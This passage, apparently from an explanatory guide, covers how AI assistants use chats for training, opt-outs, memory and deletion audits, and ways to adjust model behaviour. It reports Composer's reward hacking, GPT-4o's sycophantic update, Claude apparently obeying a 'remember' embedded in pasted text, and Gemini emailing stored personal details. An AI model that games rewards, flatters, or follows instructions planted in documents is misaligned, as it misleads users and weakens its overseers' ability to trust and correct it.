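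Cursor moves this quickly because reinforcement learning works best when the model being trained is the one that produced the replies. If Cursor waited for weeks, it would be training on replies from a model it had already replaced, and would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different groups of users. The share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures for one product. The first two measures resemble the user reactions that Composer's training rewards, so they are weaker evidence of better code than an independent test would be.

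Composer also learned ways to earn reward without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. The model reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls, which are instructions in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls, so the model learned to avoid a penalty by issuing an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and scoring them as failures.

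Another problem, which was harder to spot, was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on its edits, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Asking a question is often appropriate, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, so the rate of editing would have kept falling sharply. Staff noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

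Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with, because people trying to finish a job won't tolerate a model that only appears to do it. The case of the clarifying questions gives this limited support, because the company's monitoring revealed the problem and a single user would have had trouble seeing it. Someone whose assistant began asking more questions could reasonably have thought her instructions were unclear.

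A checkpoint may be in service for only a few hours, so two programmers who try Composer on the same day could be using different models.

### Thumbs ratings and the GPT-4o update

A change in the reward caused a more public failure at OpenAI in April 2025. An update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's account of the causes.

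OpenAI trains such updates by combining several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and pleasing to users. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. A thumbs-down often indicates a real fault, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of users made the problem worse. The company called this an early assessment and had no experiment isolating the ratings as the cause.

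The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations before release, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Such trials rely partly on thumbs ratings, which the update had been trained to improve, so a good result was weak evidence that the ratings were a good guide. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

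The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Users could see the change in tone and press thumbs-down, but they could not see that their ratings had become part of the reward or how much weight those ratings had. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it acknowledged that its release notes gave too little information. During the repair, users had no direct way to tell whether a milder reply came from the new prompt or the old model. OpenAI gave a fuller explanation on May 2, after it had withdrawn the update. It then promised to announce even subtle updates, explain their known limitations, and treat behaviour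 problems as a reason to delay a launch.

Opting out of training would not have protected anyone from this update, because the setting only controls whether a person's own conversations are used, and other people's ratings still shape the model that person receives. Someone who objects to flattery might even have more influence by leaving training on and pressing thumbs-down, though this would let the company use their conversations.

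### Ratings and other exceptions

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training rates a reply, the company may still train on the entire conversation. For example, if she discusses a medical diagnosis for forty messages and then gives a thumbs-up to a suggestion about what to cook, OpenAI may train on the discussion of the diagnosis too.

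Christakis found the same rule for xAI's Grok, where the warning appeared on a help page but not beside the opt-out setting. The rule has some justification, because a rating is hard to learn from without the text it refers to, and the user has chosen to send the rating. But pressing a thumbs-up takes much less thought than changing a privacy setting, and few people would expect one press to release everything they had written in a chat. OpenAI is more careful with its API customers, keeping this kind of sharing off until an account owner enables it. Members of the organisation see a thumbs-down button in the testing interface only after that, and pressing it gives them the option of sharing the conversation up to that point.

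Other exceptions depend on the product. ChatGPT's voice mode and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, each have their own control for sharing data. In Codex, a setting called "Include environments" covers additional material from the user's coding environment. OpenAI's Daybreak programme allows some people to do more sensitive security work. OpenAI may train on their Daybreak sessions even when the main switch is off, to strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. Anthropic makes an exception for conversations flagged by its safety classifiers. It may use these conversations for safety research and for models that enforce its policies.

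A ChatGPT user who wants to keep as much as possible out of training can take these steps:

1. Open Settings, then Data controls, and turn off "Improve the model for everyone". For a signed-in user this applies on the web and on phones. A choice made while signed out applies only to that browser.
2. Check the separate voice control and, for Codex, the "Include environments" setting.
3. Avoid rating replies in any conversation that should stay private.
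4. Use a temporary chat for sensitive subjects, and don't save it afterwards, since the account's settings would then apply to it.

The first two steps also explain how someone might turn training off and later find it on. She may be looking at a different browser or control. To find out whether the setting had changed by itself, she would need a dated record of it, such as a screenshot from the same account and device.

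### The settings compared

The main assistants use similar defaults but differ in what people give up by refusing.

| Service | Source and date | Default | Where to refuse | Retention | Effect of a thumbs rating | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI, 2026; review from Christakis, February 2026 | On | Settings, Data controls, "Improve the model for everyone" | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation | Allowed |
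| Claude | Christakis, February 2026; ratings from Anthropic, November 2025 | On since September 2025 | Settings, Privacy, "Help Improve Claude" | Up to five years with training on, 30 days with it off | Anthropic stores the whole conversation | Allowed |
| Gemini | Christakis, February 2026; 18-month figure from King and colleagues, May 2025 | On while "Keep Activity" is on | Google's activity controls | 18 months unless the user changes it; up to 72 hours with activity off | Google rules out training only if the user sends no feedback | Allowed, with a warning to users; reviewed chats kept for up to three years |
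| Grok | Christakis, February 2026 | On | On X, Privacy & Safety, "Grok & Third-party Collaborators"; separate settings on grok.com | 30-day deletion period for deleted and private chats | xAI may train on the conversation | Allowed |
| Copilot | King and colleagues, May 2025 | On | Microsoft offered an opt-out | Not indefinite | Not specified | Not specified |
| Meta AI | King and colleagues, May 2025 | On | No clear route | Indefinite | Not specified | Not specified in the policies |

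The last two rows describe Microsoft's and Meta's settings as of May 2025, and the companies may have changed them since. Meta's policies did not specify whether people read chats for training, but King and colleagues cite journalists who interviewed contract workers doing such reviews for the company. The workers said they routinely saw information that identified users, and the journalists identified at least one person from the material the workers shared.

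In ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, opting out of training applies to new chats but not to conversations the company has already used. In Claude, if someone reopens an old conversation after accepting the 2025 terms, their current training setting applies to it. If they left training on, adding one question could make a conversation from years earlier available for training.

Refusing training disrupts ordinary use most in Google's Gemini. With "Keep Activity" off, Gemini keeps chats only in short-term storage, so users can't easily return to earlier work. Outside the UK and the European Economic Area, they also lose features that depend on saved chats, such as personalisation. ChatGPT and Claude let users refuse training without losing their chat history. A Gemini user's decision to refuse may therefore reflect how little they value their chat history as much as how strongly they object to training.

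### What two studies of the policies found

King and colleagues examined 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They started from each company's main privacy policy in May 2025, followed the links to related policies and opened new accounts to find the documents that users see. They sorted the statements in these documents using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's work.

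The researchers concluded that all six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence was weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention the practice, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot that said Amazon could use interactions to improve its AI models. Anthropic had trained only with users' explicit permission until September 2025, and the researchers updated their findings to include the change. Four of the six companies appeared to include children's chats in training. Business customers' chats were generally excluded unless the customers opted in.

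Important details were often missing from the main policy, and the team had to read six documents to understand OpenAI's practices. They also criticised the label on ChatGPT's switch, "Improve the model for everyone", for presenting a decision about personal data as a contribution to the public good. They argue that this uses guilt to discourage refusal, but they didn't test whether another label would lead more people to opt out. Earlier research shows that most people leave default settings alone, so the default probably matters more than the label.

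Christakis studied five services: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Between February 1 and 23, 2026, he collected their policies, help pages, settings screens and on-screen warnings, and compared the information they gave an ordinary adult user. DeepSeek's policy gave users a right to refuse training but did not clearly explain where to find the setting. Grok's setting was easier to find, but X's new terms, in force from January 2026, gave the company a licence to use prompts and replies "for any purpose". He thought this licence appeared to undercut the narrower promise that came with the setting.

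He calls the overall problem "structural opacity" and says his findings do not show widespread abuse. Many of the rules he criticises are public, but they are spread across several documents. Companies also use phrases such as "improve the model" to cover training, safety work and general product development, without saying which of these opting out stops. He wants providers to separate these uses in their settings, to stop treating a rating as permission to train on a conversation when the user has opted out, and to offer a "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health, with no training, no advertising and strict limits on staff access.

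His evidence of opacity is strong, because anyone can compare the documents with the screens. His evidence that there is no abuse is much weaker, because he did not inspect the companies' systems and so could not have discovered a provider that ignored its own switch. King and colleagues' study has the same limit. Both studies describe what companies have promised or reserved the right to do, and testing whether they keep to it requires other methods.

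Anthropic's 2025 change is also relevant to whether a user's choice lasts. Existing users saw the new switch when accepting revised terms, with a deadline of September 28. This made it more visible than a setting buried in a menu, and people could still refuse. But anyone who had chosen Claude because it did not train on chats by default now had to act to keep that arrangement.

### The right to object in Europe

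The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the European Union a right to object to some uses of their personal data, whatever settings a company offers. The GDPR requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data. One basis is consent, which the company must ask for first. Another is "legitimate interests", which lets a company use the data without asking if its purpose is lawful, the use is necessary, and people's interests and rights do not outweigh the company's. When a company relies on legitimate interests, people can object for reasons connected with their own situation. The company must then stop using their data for that purpose unless it can show compelling grounds that override their interests, or needs the data for a legal claim.

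OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* names legitimate interests as the legal basis for using personal information in training. King and colleagues found that every company in their study that mentioned the GDPR relied on the same basis. OpenAI accepts objections to this use through its Privacy Portal or by email. It asks for specifics, such as web addresses or examples of replies that contain the information, and may ask for proof of identity. It considers each request individually and may refuse. A person whose request is refused can complain to the data protection authority in their country.

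Turning off a switch is quicker than objecting, since the user doesn't have to give reasons or wait for a decision. The right to object covers more people. Someone without a ChatGPT account has no switch to turn off, but she can object if training data includes a web page about her.

The right to object could matter particularly to people who use Meta's products. In the policies that King and colleagues read, Meta gave no clear way to refuse training on chats with Meta AI. It also said it trained on posts, photos and captions from its other products, though not private messages. Where Meta relies on legitimate interests for this, users in the EU can object even if the app offers no switch, and Meta has to stop or justify continuing. They can also object to the use of their personal data in a friend's post, which their own account settings might not cover. Meta would still have to find that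 data, which is much easier for a name in a caption than for a face in the background of a photo.

An objection works best before training begins, because the company can fairly easily leave a person's posts out of the next data set, but removing their influence from an existing model is technically much harder.

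## Reading, correcting and deleting what an assistant remembers

An assistant's memory is ordinary text, so a user can read, correct or delete a sentence about herself, and her next chat can reflect the change. Finding everything the assistant remembers about her is harder, because it may draw on a list she can open, her old conversations, and notes that no page shows in full.

### How a remark reaches a later reply

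Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for a dinner recipe and mentions that she is vegetarian. In the design that OpenAI launched in April 2024, the model can write the recipe and also send a short sentence, such as "User is vegetarian", to software called the bio tool, which adds it to a list of saved memories on her account. The model can do this on its own or when she asks it to, for example by writing "remember that I'm vegetarian".

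These lists went out of date. An entry about an upcoming trip to Singapore, for example, stayed after the trip. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, announced in mid-2026, describes the replacement, a background process that reads many of a user's conversations and writes an account of her. OpenAI introduced a first version in April 2025 to supplement the list, and the 2026 version can work without the list. The newer version also revises its text as time passes, so what ChatGPT stores about a user can change without her saying anything new. For example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

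A short list of memories can go into the context whole, but years of old chats are too long, so the software has to search them. Providers publish few details of how they do this. A common method converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that passages with related meanings get similar numbers. The software converts the user's new message too, and compares it with each stored passage:

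cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. "What should I cook tonight?" becomes (0.9, 0.1), a memory about being vegetarian becomes (0.8, 0.3), and a memory about writing Python code becomes (0.1, 0.9). The question's similarity is 0.97 to the first memory and 0.22 to the second, so the software would add the first to the context and leave out the second.

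With this kind of search, a question about one subject can bring up a detail that "What do you remember about me?" misses, because the broad question isn't especially close to any single passage.

Other assistants also combine several stores. Claude's paid plans include a retrieval-based search of past chats and a separate memory. Each Claude project has its own memory space, according to Anthropic, so the same question can get different answers inside and outside a project. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains that Gemini users can save facts about their life, work or preferences. Another setting, announced in Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*, lets Gemini pick up details from past conversations automatically.

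### What users think memory is

Many people misunderstand how an assistant's memory works. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, mainly about ChatGPT's memory. Some believed that memory lasted only as long as one chat window. Others thought the company added their conversations to the model's training data. A third group described software that summarises conversations and picks out points to keep, which is close to the truth. Many said they didn't know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

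The mistakes matter because people act on them. Someone who thinks that closing the window erases everything may write more than she otherwise would. Someone who thinks memory is part of the model may see no point in deleting an entry, although deletion can take the entry out of her next context. (She would be partly right about training, since OpenAI may train on remembered information when the training switch is on.)

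One participant had turned memory on but never opened the page for managing it. Another could delete a memory in the app but doubted that this removed it from the company's database. Participants wanted to approve memories before the software saved them, to see which memory a reply had used, and to read and delete whatever the assistant had inferred. The participants were few, young and well educated, so the interviews can't establish how common each belief is.

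### Four ways to look

A user who wants to know what an assistant has stored about her can:

1. Open the memory page. In ChatGPT it is under Settings, Personalization, Memory, and it contains a list of saved memories or a written summary, depending on the account.
2. Ask the assistant a general question, such as "What do you remember about me?"
3. Ask about particular subjects, such as health, money or family, without supplying the answer. It helps to ask more than once.
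4. Request a copy of the personal data that the company holds.

Asking questions in an ordinary chat can create new memories. ChatGPT users can avoid this with a temporary chat, which can still use existing memories if they choose "Personalized" before it begins.

The memory page may be incomplete by design. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes the summary as a high-level view that can omit details the company considers less relevant or unsuitable, and details from sources the page doesn't list individually. By contrast, Anthropic announced in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* (August 2026) that users can see everything Claude remembers, topic by topic, and edit or delete any of it. It also said that Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health or beliefs unless the user turns them on.

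ChatGPT now displays some of the memories behind a reply, as Zhang's participants had asked. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal* reports that from January 2026, ChatGPT showed Plus and Pro subscribers a list of any past chats it used to answer a question. OpenAI later extended this to saved memories and other material, across all of ChatGPT's models. Users can tap a button under a reply to see the list and correct or delete items in it. VentureBeat's *GPT-5.5 Instant shows you what it remembered* reports that OpenAI admits the list may not include every factor that shaped an answer. The list also leaves out any memory that no reply has used yet.

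The legal request rests on Article 15 of the GDPR, which gives people a right to a copy of the personal data that a company processes about them. ChatGPT's export contains the user's conversations and, for accounts with saved memories, the messages the model sent to the bio tool. Users can search the file for "bio" to find each saved sentence and the message they wrote before it, a history that the memory page may not show. But this search finds only memories written during a chat. The newer background process may write text without leaving such a message, so users should request summaries and inferences as well as conversations.

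### What 80 people's files contained

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this right of access for research in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysing data that 80 regular ChatGPT users had requested and donated. Twenty-seven of the donors lived in the United States and most of the others in Europe. The files contained 2,050 memory entries, belonging to 65 of the donors. In the conversations that produced these entries, about one prompt in eleven led to a memory.

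Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message with a phrase such as "remember", "save" or "add to memory". The researchers conclude that ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked. They identified requests by matching keywords, so "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian" might not have counted. The keywords they list are English, and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. But even if the search had missed three out of every four requests, more than four-fifths of the entries would still have been created without a request. OpenAI's rules allow ChatGPT to save useful details unasked, which may suit people who dislike repeating themselves.

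The contents are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's rules. According to Dash and colleagues, the company's help pages in January 2026 said ChatGPT was trained not to save sensitive information unless the user asked. Yet 28% of entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it. A separate count found that 7% of entries contained data in the "special categories" that the law protects more strictly, such as health and religion, and 54% of participants had at least one such entry. GPT-4o labelled the entries. When two of the researchers labelled a sample of 100 by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time and with the model 74% of the time, so these percentages are approximate.

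GPT-4o also classified 52% of entries as containing psychological content, including one that recorded a fear of failure over career decisions. But nearly three-quarters of these entries concerned desires, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, so many of them contain information that few people would mind an assistant knowing.

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of entries were grounded in the user's own context, based on how many of a memory's words also appeared in the user's history, including earlier memories. Compared with only the message that triggered the entry, the overlap fell to 47%. An entry can share words with the history and still be inaccurate, so a second test is more informative. In that test, GPT-4o classified 77% of entries as stated in or paraphrased from the history, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as having weak or no support. When someone asked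 for bands like Nirvana, the assistant saved "User likes Nirvana", which is a fair guess but not something the person had said. Some entries scored low because GPT-4o didn't have access to files the user had uploaded.

The same team tried to stop sensitive memories from forming by training models to rewrite a message before the user sends it. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test on about 36 messages, at least 94% of the rewritten versions revealed less about the user, according to GPT-4o. The researchers compared the answers themselves and judged that roughly nine in ten of the rewritten messages were still as useful. A careful user can do this by hand, but the advice she gets won't take her situation into account.

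### Planting facts in five assistants

Donated files can't show what a company leaves out of them. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, put known facts into accounts and then looked for them. They invented two people and gave them 83 kinds of personal attribute, from diet and job to credit score, medical history and drug use. The values were canaries, distinctive made-up facts whose later appearance shows that a system has stored them. For instance, they preferred to give a young adult a rare chronic illness rather than a common one, because a chatbot would be less likely to guess it.

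In June and July 2026 the researchers gave these facts to free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot. They mentioned the facts in chats about ordinary tasks, such as writing an email or planning expenses, and never asked the assistant to remember anything. They then deleted the chat history, left the memories in place and inspected each account.

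ChatGPT's memory page contained 33 of the 83 attributes. When the researchers asked ChatGPT what it remembered about them, it disclosed 26. Specific questions of the form "Do you remember my blood type? If yes, tell me exactly" revealed about 59. All the methods together recovered 67, so the page showed about half of what the researchers could recover.

Those counts include any attribute that turned up at least once. Only 35% of ChatGPT's individual answers to specific questions disclosed the attribute, so a user can conclude little from a single "no". The way of asking matters too. The researchers also set tasks that needed the fact, demanded that the assistant urgently finish a sentence, and invented scenarios in which the user had authority and little time. When asked directly, Copilot answered that it had no record of a birth date, but it disclosed the date in response to another kind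 of prompt.

Claude's memory page and its answers to specific questions each contained 21 attributes, but its answer to the general question contained only five. Gemini and Copilot showed none of the facts on a memory page, but when asked specific questions, Gemini gave about 25 and Copilot gave 29. Gemini's users may now be able to see more. In August 2026, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) had entries on saved information and past chats, and by October Google (2026) also listed a "Memory summary" setting.

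Jarin and colleagues attribute the difference between the page and the assistant's answers to internal memory that users can't see. Some difference is expected for ChatGPT, since OpenAI acknowledges that its summary is incomplete. The extra facts might have come from the background process, or from deleted chats that OpenAI had not yet erased. The audit could not distinguish a separate hidden store from slow deletion, though this may matter little to users, who can't correct information they can't find in either case.

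In a second set of chats, the user pasted in an email or document containing the facts and a phrase such as "remember", then asked the assistant to summarise or rewrite it. The share of attributes that the researchers could recover rose from 40% to 65% for Copilot and from 31% to 47% for Claude. Claude had stored none of the identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses, after the ordinary chats, but it stored half of them after the pasted text. The model apparently treated a phrase inside the document as an instruction, although the user had asked only for help with the text.

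An assistant can also send memories outside the user's account. Of the five assistants, only Gemini would send emails by itself in these tests. Given prompts designed to draw out memories, it included the requested attribute in 31.9% of its emailed answers, even though the attribute wasn't in the current conversation. Over the whole test, 59 of the 83 attributes reached the recipient at least once, including a home address and details of a miscarriage.

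### What deletion removes

Providers describe several kinds of deletion, and they are easy to confuse. The controls in ChatGPT, as OpenAI explains them, work as follows.

| Action | What it removes or stops | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't mention this again" | Reduces later mentions | The chat, file or email that the information came from |
| Delete a saved memory | Its use in later personalisation | Mentions in past chats; possibly a log, for up to 30 days |
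| Delete a chat | The conversation | Any saved memory made from it |
| Turn off "Reference chat history" | Information drawn from past chats, within 30 days | The chats themselves and the saved memories |
| "Delete and turn off memory" | The information in the summary | Past chats, from which ChatGPT may build new memories if the user turns memory on again |
| Disconnect an app | Future access to the app | Past chats that already used its content |

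Deleting a chat is probably the most misleading of these, because many people would expect everything learned from the chat to go with it. OpenAI's earlier announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, had already warned that it doesn't. OpenAI also keeps any file the user saved separately until she deletes it from her library too. Even with memory off, OpenAI may use some context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

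Claude's settings have separate options for pausing and resetting memory. Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory* reports Anthropic's warning that a reset is permanent and that Claude starts from scratch if the user turns memory on again.

### What remained after deletion

Jarin and colleagues also tested deletion. They deleted the chats and memories, waited 48 hours, and asked their questions again. The table gives the percentage of answers that still disclosed the attribute in question. "Other questions" are the tasks, urgent demands and invented scenarios.

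| Assistant | Specific questions, after ordinary chats | Other questions, after ordinary chats | Specific questions, after pasted text | Other questions, after pasted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 6.4% | 28.3% | 9.9% |
| Gemini | 0.0% | 2.9% | 7.9% | 3.9% |
| Copilot | 23.8% | 13.7% | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| Claude | 0.6% | 0.3% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Replika | 13.4% | 12.1% | 17.8% | 18.2% |

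The researchers' conclusion that deletion is unreliable in all five assistants is too strong for some of the figures. A language model, GPT-4.1, decided whether each answer disclosed the fact, and it matched human judgement on 99% of a sample of 500. Because that means an error rate of about 1%, Claude's 0.6% and 0.3% can't be distinguished from zero. The paper also gives deletion steps for the other four assistants but none for Replika, so it is unclear what Replika's users would have to do to get the same result. The test used only two invented people, so one account on which deletion failed could change an assistant's figure considerably.

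Some answers may have been lucky guesses. Jarin and colleagues made the values unusual, but that is hard to do for gender, relationship status or whether someone drinks. They don't report putting the same questions to new accounts that never received the facts, which would give a rate of correct guesses to subtract. If such accounts were right 10% of the time, for example, guessing couldn't explain about 17 points of ChatGPT's 26.7%.

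Copilot's results partly make up for this. Before the researchers deleted its memories, 24.8% of its answers to specific questions disclosed the fact after ordinary chats, and 33.3% did after pasted text. Deletion barely changed the first figure, which fell to 23.8%, but cut the second to 1.9%. Both sets of tests used the same facts and questions, so if guessing had produced the 23.8%, it should have produced a similar figure after the pasted text, unless Microsoft changed the model in between. Deletion seems more likely to have failed or been slow after the ordinary chats and worked after the pasted text.

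This comparison isn't possible for ChatGPT. Its figures fell from 35.0% to 26.7% after ordinary chats and from 45.5% to 28.3% after pasted text. The remaining rates could reflect either steady guessing or a store that the deletion didn't reach. But the remaining details included ulcerative colitis and the approval of a particular US work visa, which a chatbot would seldom guess, so at least some of the information had probably survived.

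The deleted information may not have survived for long. The researchers waited two days because providers warn of delays, but several of OpenAI's own time limits are as long as 30 days. A test on the third day can show that deletion isn't prompt, but showing that it failed would require a second test after a month.

OpenAI was also changing the system at about that time. The researchers used free accounts, and the company planned to extend its new background memory to free accounts in the weeks after the mid-2026 announcement. The researchers cleared ChatGPT's chats and its list of saved memories. If their accounts already had the new system, a summary written from the chats could have remained, because it has its own deletion command. This would explain the result without a secret store, though a user who had pressed both "delete all" buttons could reasonably feel misled.

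To remove a fact from ChatGPT as thoroughly as the controls allow, a user has to go through each place that might contain it:

1. Delete the chats that mention it, including archived ones.
2. Delete it from the saved memories and the memory summary, whichever the account has.
3. Delete any library file that contains it, and disconnect apps that could supply it again.
4. After 30 days, open a personalised temporary chat and ask about the subject several times, in different ways, without stating the fact.

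If the assistant repeats the fact, and the fact is too unusual to guess, she knows that a copy remains somewhere. If it doesn't, she can't be as sure that the fact is gone, because an assistant can deny having a detail in one chat and produce it in the next.

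## Adjusting how a model behaves

Deleting a memory removes a fact from an assistant's context. Users may also want to change how the assistant replies, for example to get shorter answers or less flattery. They can write instructions, fine-tune a model through a provider's service, steer its activations, or run downloaded weights on a computer they control. Methods that give users access to more of the system require more skill but don't always work better.

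| Method | What the user needs | What it alters | How long it lasts | What it can't override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom instructions and personality settings | An account | The text in the context | Until the user edits them | Higher-priority instructions; the provider's filters |
| Fine-tuning through a provider | Example conversations, and usually a paid developer account | A separate version of the weights, or a small set added to them | Until the provider retires the model | The provider's rules, and filters that run outside the model |
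| Steering | Access to activations while the model runs | The activations; the weights stay the same | While the software applies it | Checks on the finished reply; limits on what the model can do |
| Downloaded weights | The files and suitable hardware | Anything, including the weights and system prompt | As long as the user keeps the files | Limits on what the model can do; the licence and the law |

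### Why an instruction is a request

Assistants such as ChatGPT let users choose a personality from a list and write custom instructions, which are standing requests such as "use metric units". The software adds the text for these settings to the context of later chats. Sliders can work this way too. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) describes a chatbot with sliders for adjusting its personality traits, which 60 people tried online. Its software wrote the current slider values into the prompt with every message.

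A setting in ordinary software, such as turning off notifications, usually has a fixed effect, but an instruction to a language model only changes the probabilities of the tokens that come after it. "Don't use bullet points" makes a bullet point less likely, but other text in the context can make it more likely again. For example, the system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 includes an instruction to answer briefly. If a user writes custom instructions requesting full explanations, the model receives both instructions at once, and saved memories can add a third.

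OpenAI has published rules for such conflicts in its Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every instruction has a level of authority, and the model should put the higher level first. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, gives this order:

1. Platform rules, which come from OpenAI.
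2. Instructions from the developer whose product uses the model.
3. Instructions from the user.
4. Guidelines, which are OpenAI's defaults.
5. Untrusted text, such as a web page or an attached file, which the model should not obey by default.

Within a level, explicit instructions take priority over implied ones, and later instructions over earlier ones. A request typed during a chat should therefore override a conflicting custom instruction.

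Neither developers nor users can override platform rules. In the February version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) describes these rules as mostly prohibitions, covering matters such as catastrophic risks, physical harm to people and breaking the law. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that most of the document consists of guidelines, so users have wide freedom over style. They have less freedom inside another company's product. If an airline instructs its chatbot to discuss only travel, the chatbot should decline a passenger's request for help with her tax return.

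The Model Spec describes intended behaviour, and a model can depart from it. Other companies' models can fail in similar ways. In tests by Jarin and colleagues, for example, Claude apparently obeyed the word "remember" inside a pasted document.

### Long conversations

An instruction that works at first can lose its effect later in a chat. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far models' outputs diverged from those of a reference model over many turns. It used artificial rewriting tasks and τ-Bench, in which a language model plays a customer with a goal and rules to follow. The divergence levelled off instead of growing throughout the conversation, and reminders of the goal reduced it. This supports repeating an important instruction from time to time, as the personality sliders did automatically. However, divergence doesn't measure how often a model broke an instruction, and the τ-Bench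 test concerned simulated customers, not assistants.

Routing can also affect whether a model follows instructions. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested what happens when one model continues a conversation that another began. It used two tests, one of answering questions about a passage and one, Multi-IF, of following instructions over several turns. Switching models for only the last turn measurably changed the results, and the models' separate scores did not predict the change. On Multi-IF, a weaker model sometimes did better after a stronger one, whose earlier replies had set a pattern of following the instructions. A model switch may therefore be why an assistant suddenly ignores a user's preferred format, even though the user's instructions are still in the context.

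### Fine-tuning

Some preferences are easier to show than to describe. If a provider offers fine-tuning, a customer can upload example conversations, and the provider trains a version of the model on them for that customer. A clinic could supply several hundred letters in its house style, and the model would then tend to write that way without instructions. When the provider retires the underlying model, the clinic has to repeat the fine-tuning on a newer one.

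The provider still decides which models customers can train and which examples to accept. Its classifiers run outside the model, so they can keep checking requests and replies. The model may also learn things from the examples that the customer didn't intend. If every letter in the clinic's collection is reassuring, the model may learn to sound reassuring about bad test results.

Steering lets the user raise or lower a number that sets the strength of a behaviour. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that prompting lacks an explicit way to adjust this strength continuously, and that fine-tuning requires more training.

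### Reading and changing activations

Steering depends on the finding that many attributes correspond roughly to directions in a model's activations. A linear probe is a small formula that uses such a direction to estimate whether an attribute is present:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of numbers, and b is a single number. Researchers fit w and b using examples with and without the attribute. The term w·h means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1.

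Steering adds a direction v to the activations while the model is writing:

h′ = h + a v

The number a sets the strength. One simple way to find v is to average the activations for texts that express a concept and subtract the average for texts that don't.

Suppose a model had only two activations instead of thousands, with values h = (2, 1). A probe for "this user is an expert" has w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −3, so its output is sigmoid(1.2 + 0.8 − 3) = sigmoid(−1), or about 0.27. Steering along v = (0.6, 0.8) with a = 4 changes the activations to (4.4, 4.2) and raises the probe's output to about 0.95. The model should now answer as it would answer an expert.

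The activations also have to represent what the question is about. Suppose the direction (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to v, records that the question is about cooking. The original activations have a value of 1.6 − 0.6 = 1 in that direction, and steering doesn't change it. But language models usually rescale their activations before each layer, so the value's effect depends on its size relative to their total length. It starts at 45% of that length, then falls to 16% when a = 4 and about 2% when a = 40, where the activations are (26, 33). The probe's estimate has risen only from 0.95 to almost 1, but the information about cooking is now so weak that the reply may have little to do with the question or stop making sense.

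In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that increasing the steering strength made replies less relevant to the user's instruction with every steering method they tested. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) had to find a separate range of strengths for each behaviour, because excessive steering often made the text degenerate.

### A dashboard of the model's guesses about its user

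In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used probes and steering to show people what a chatbot assumed about them and let them change those assumptions. They worked with LLaMa2Chat-13B, whose weights anyone could download, and chose four user attributes: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

To train the probes, the researchers had language models write 13,900 conversations in which the user had a given attribute. They added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", to each conversation and trained the probes on the activations at that sentence's last token. On conversations not used in training, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

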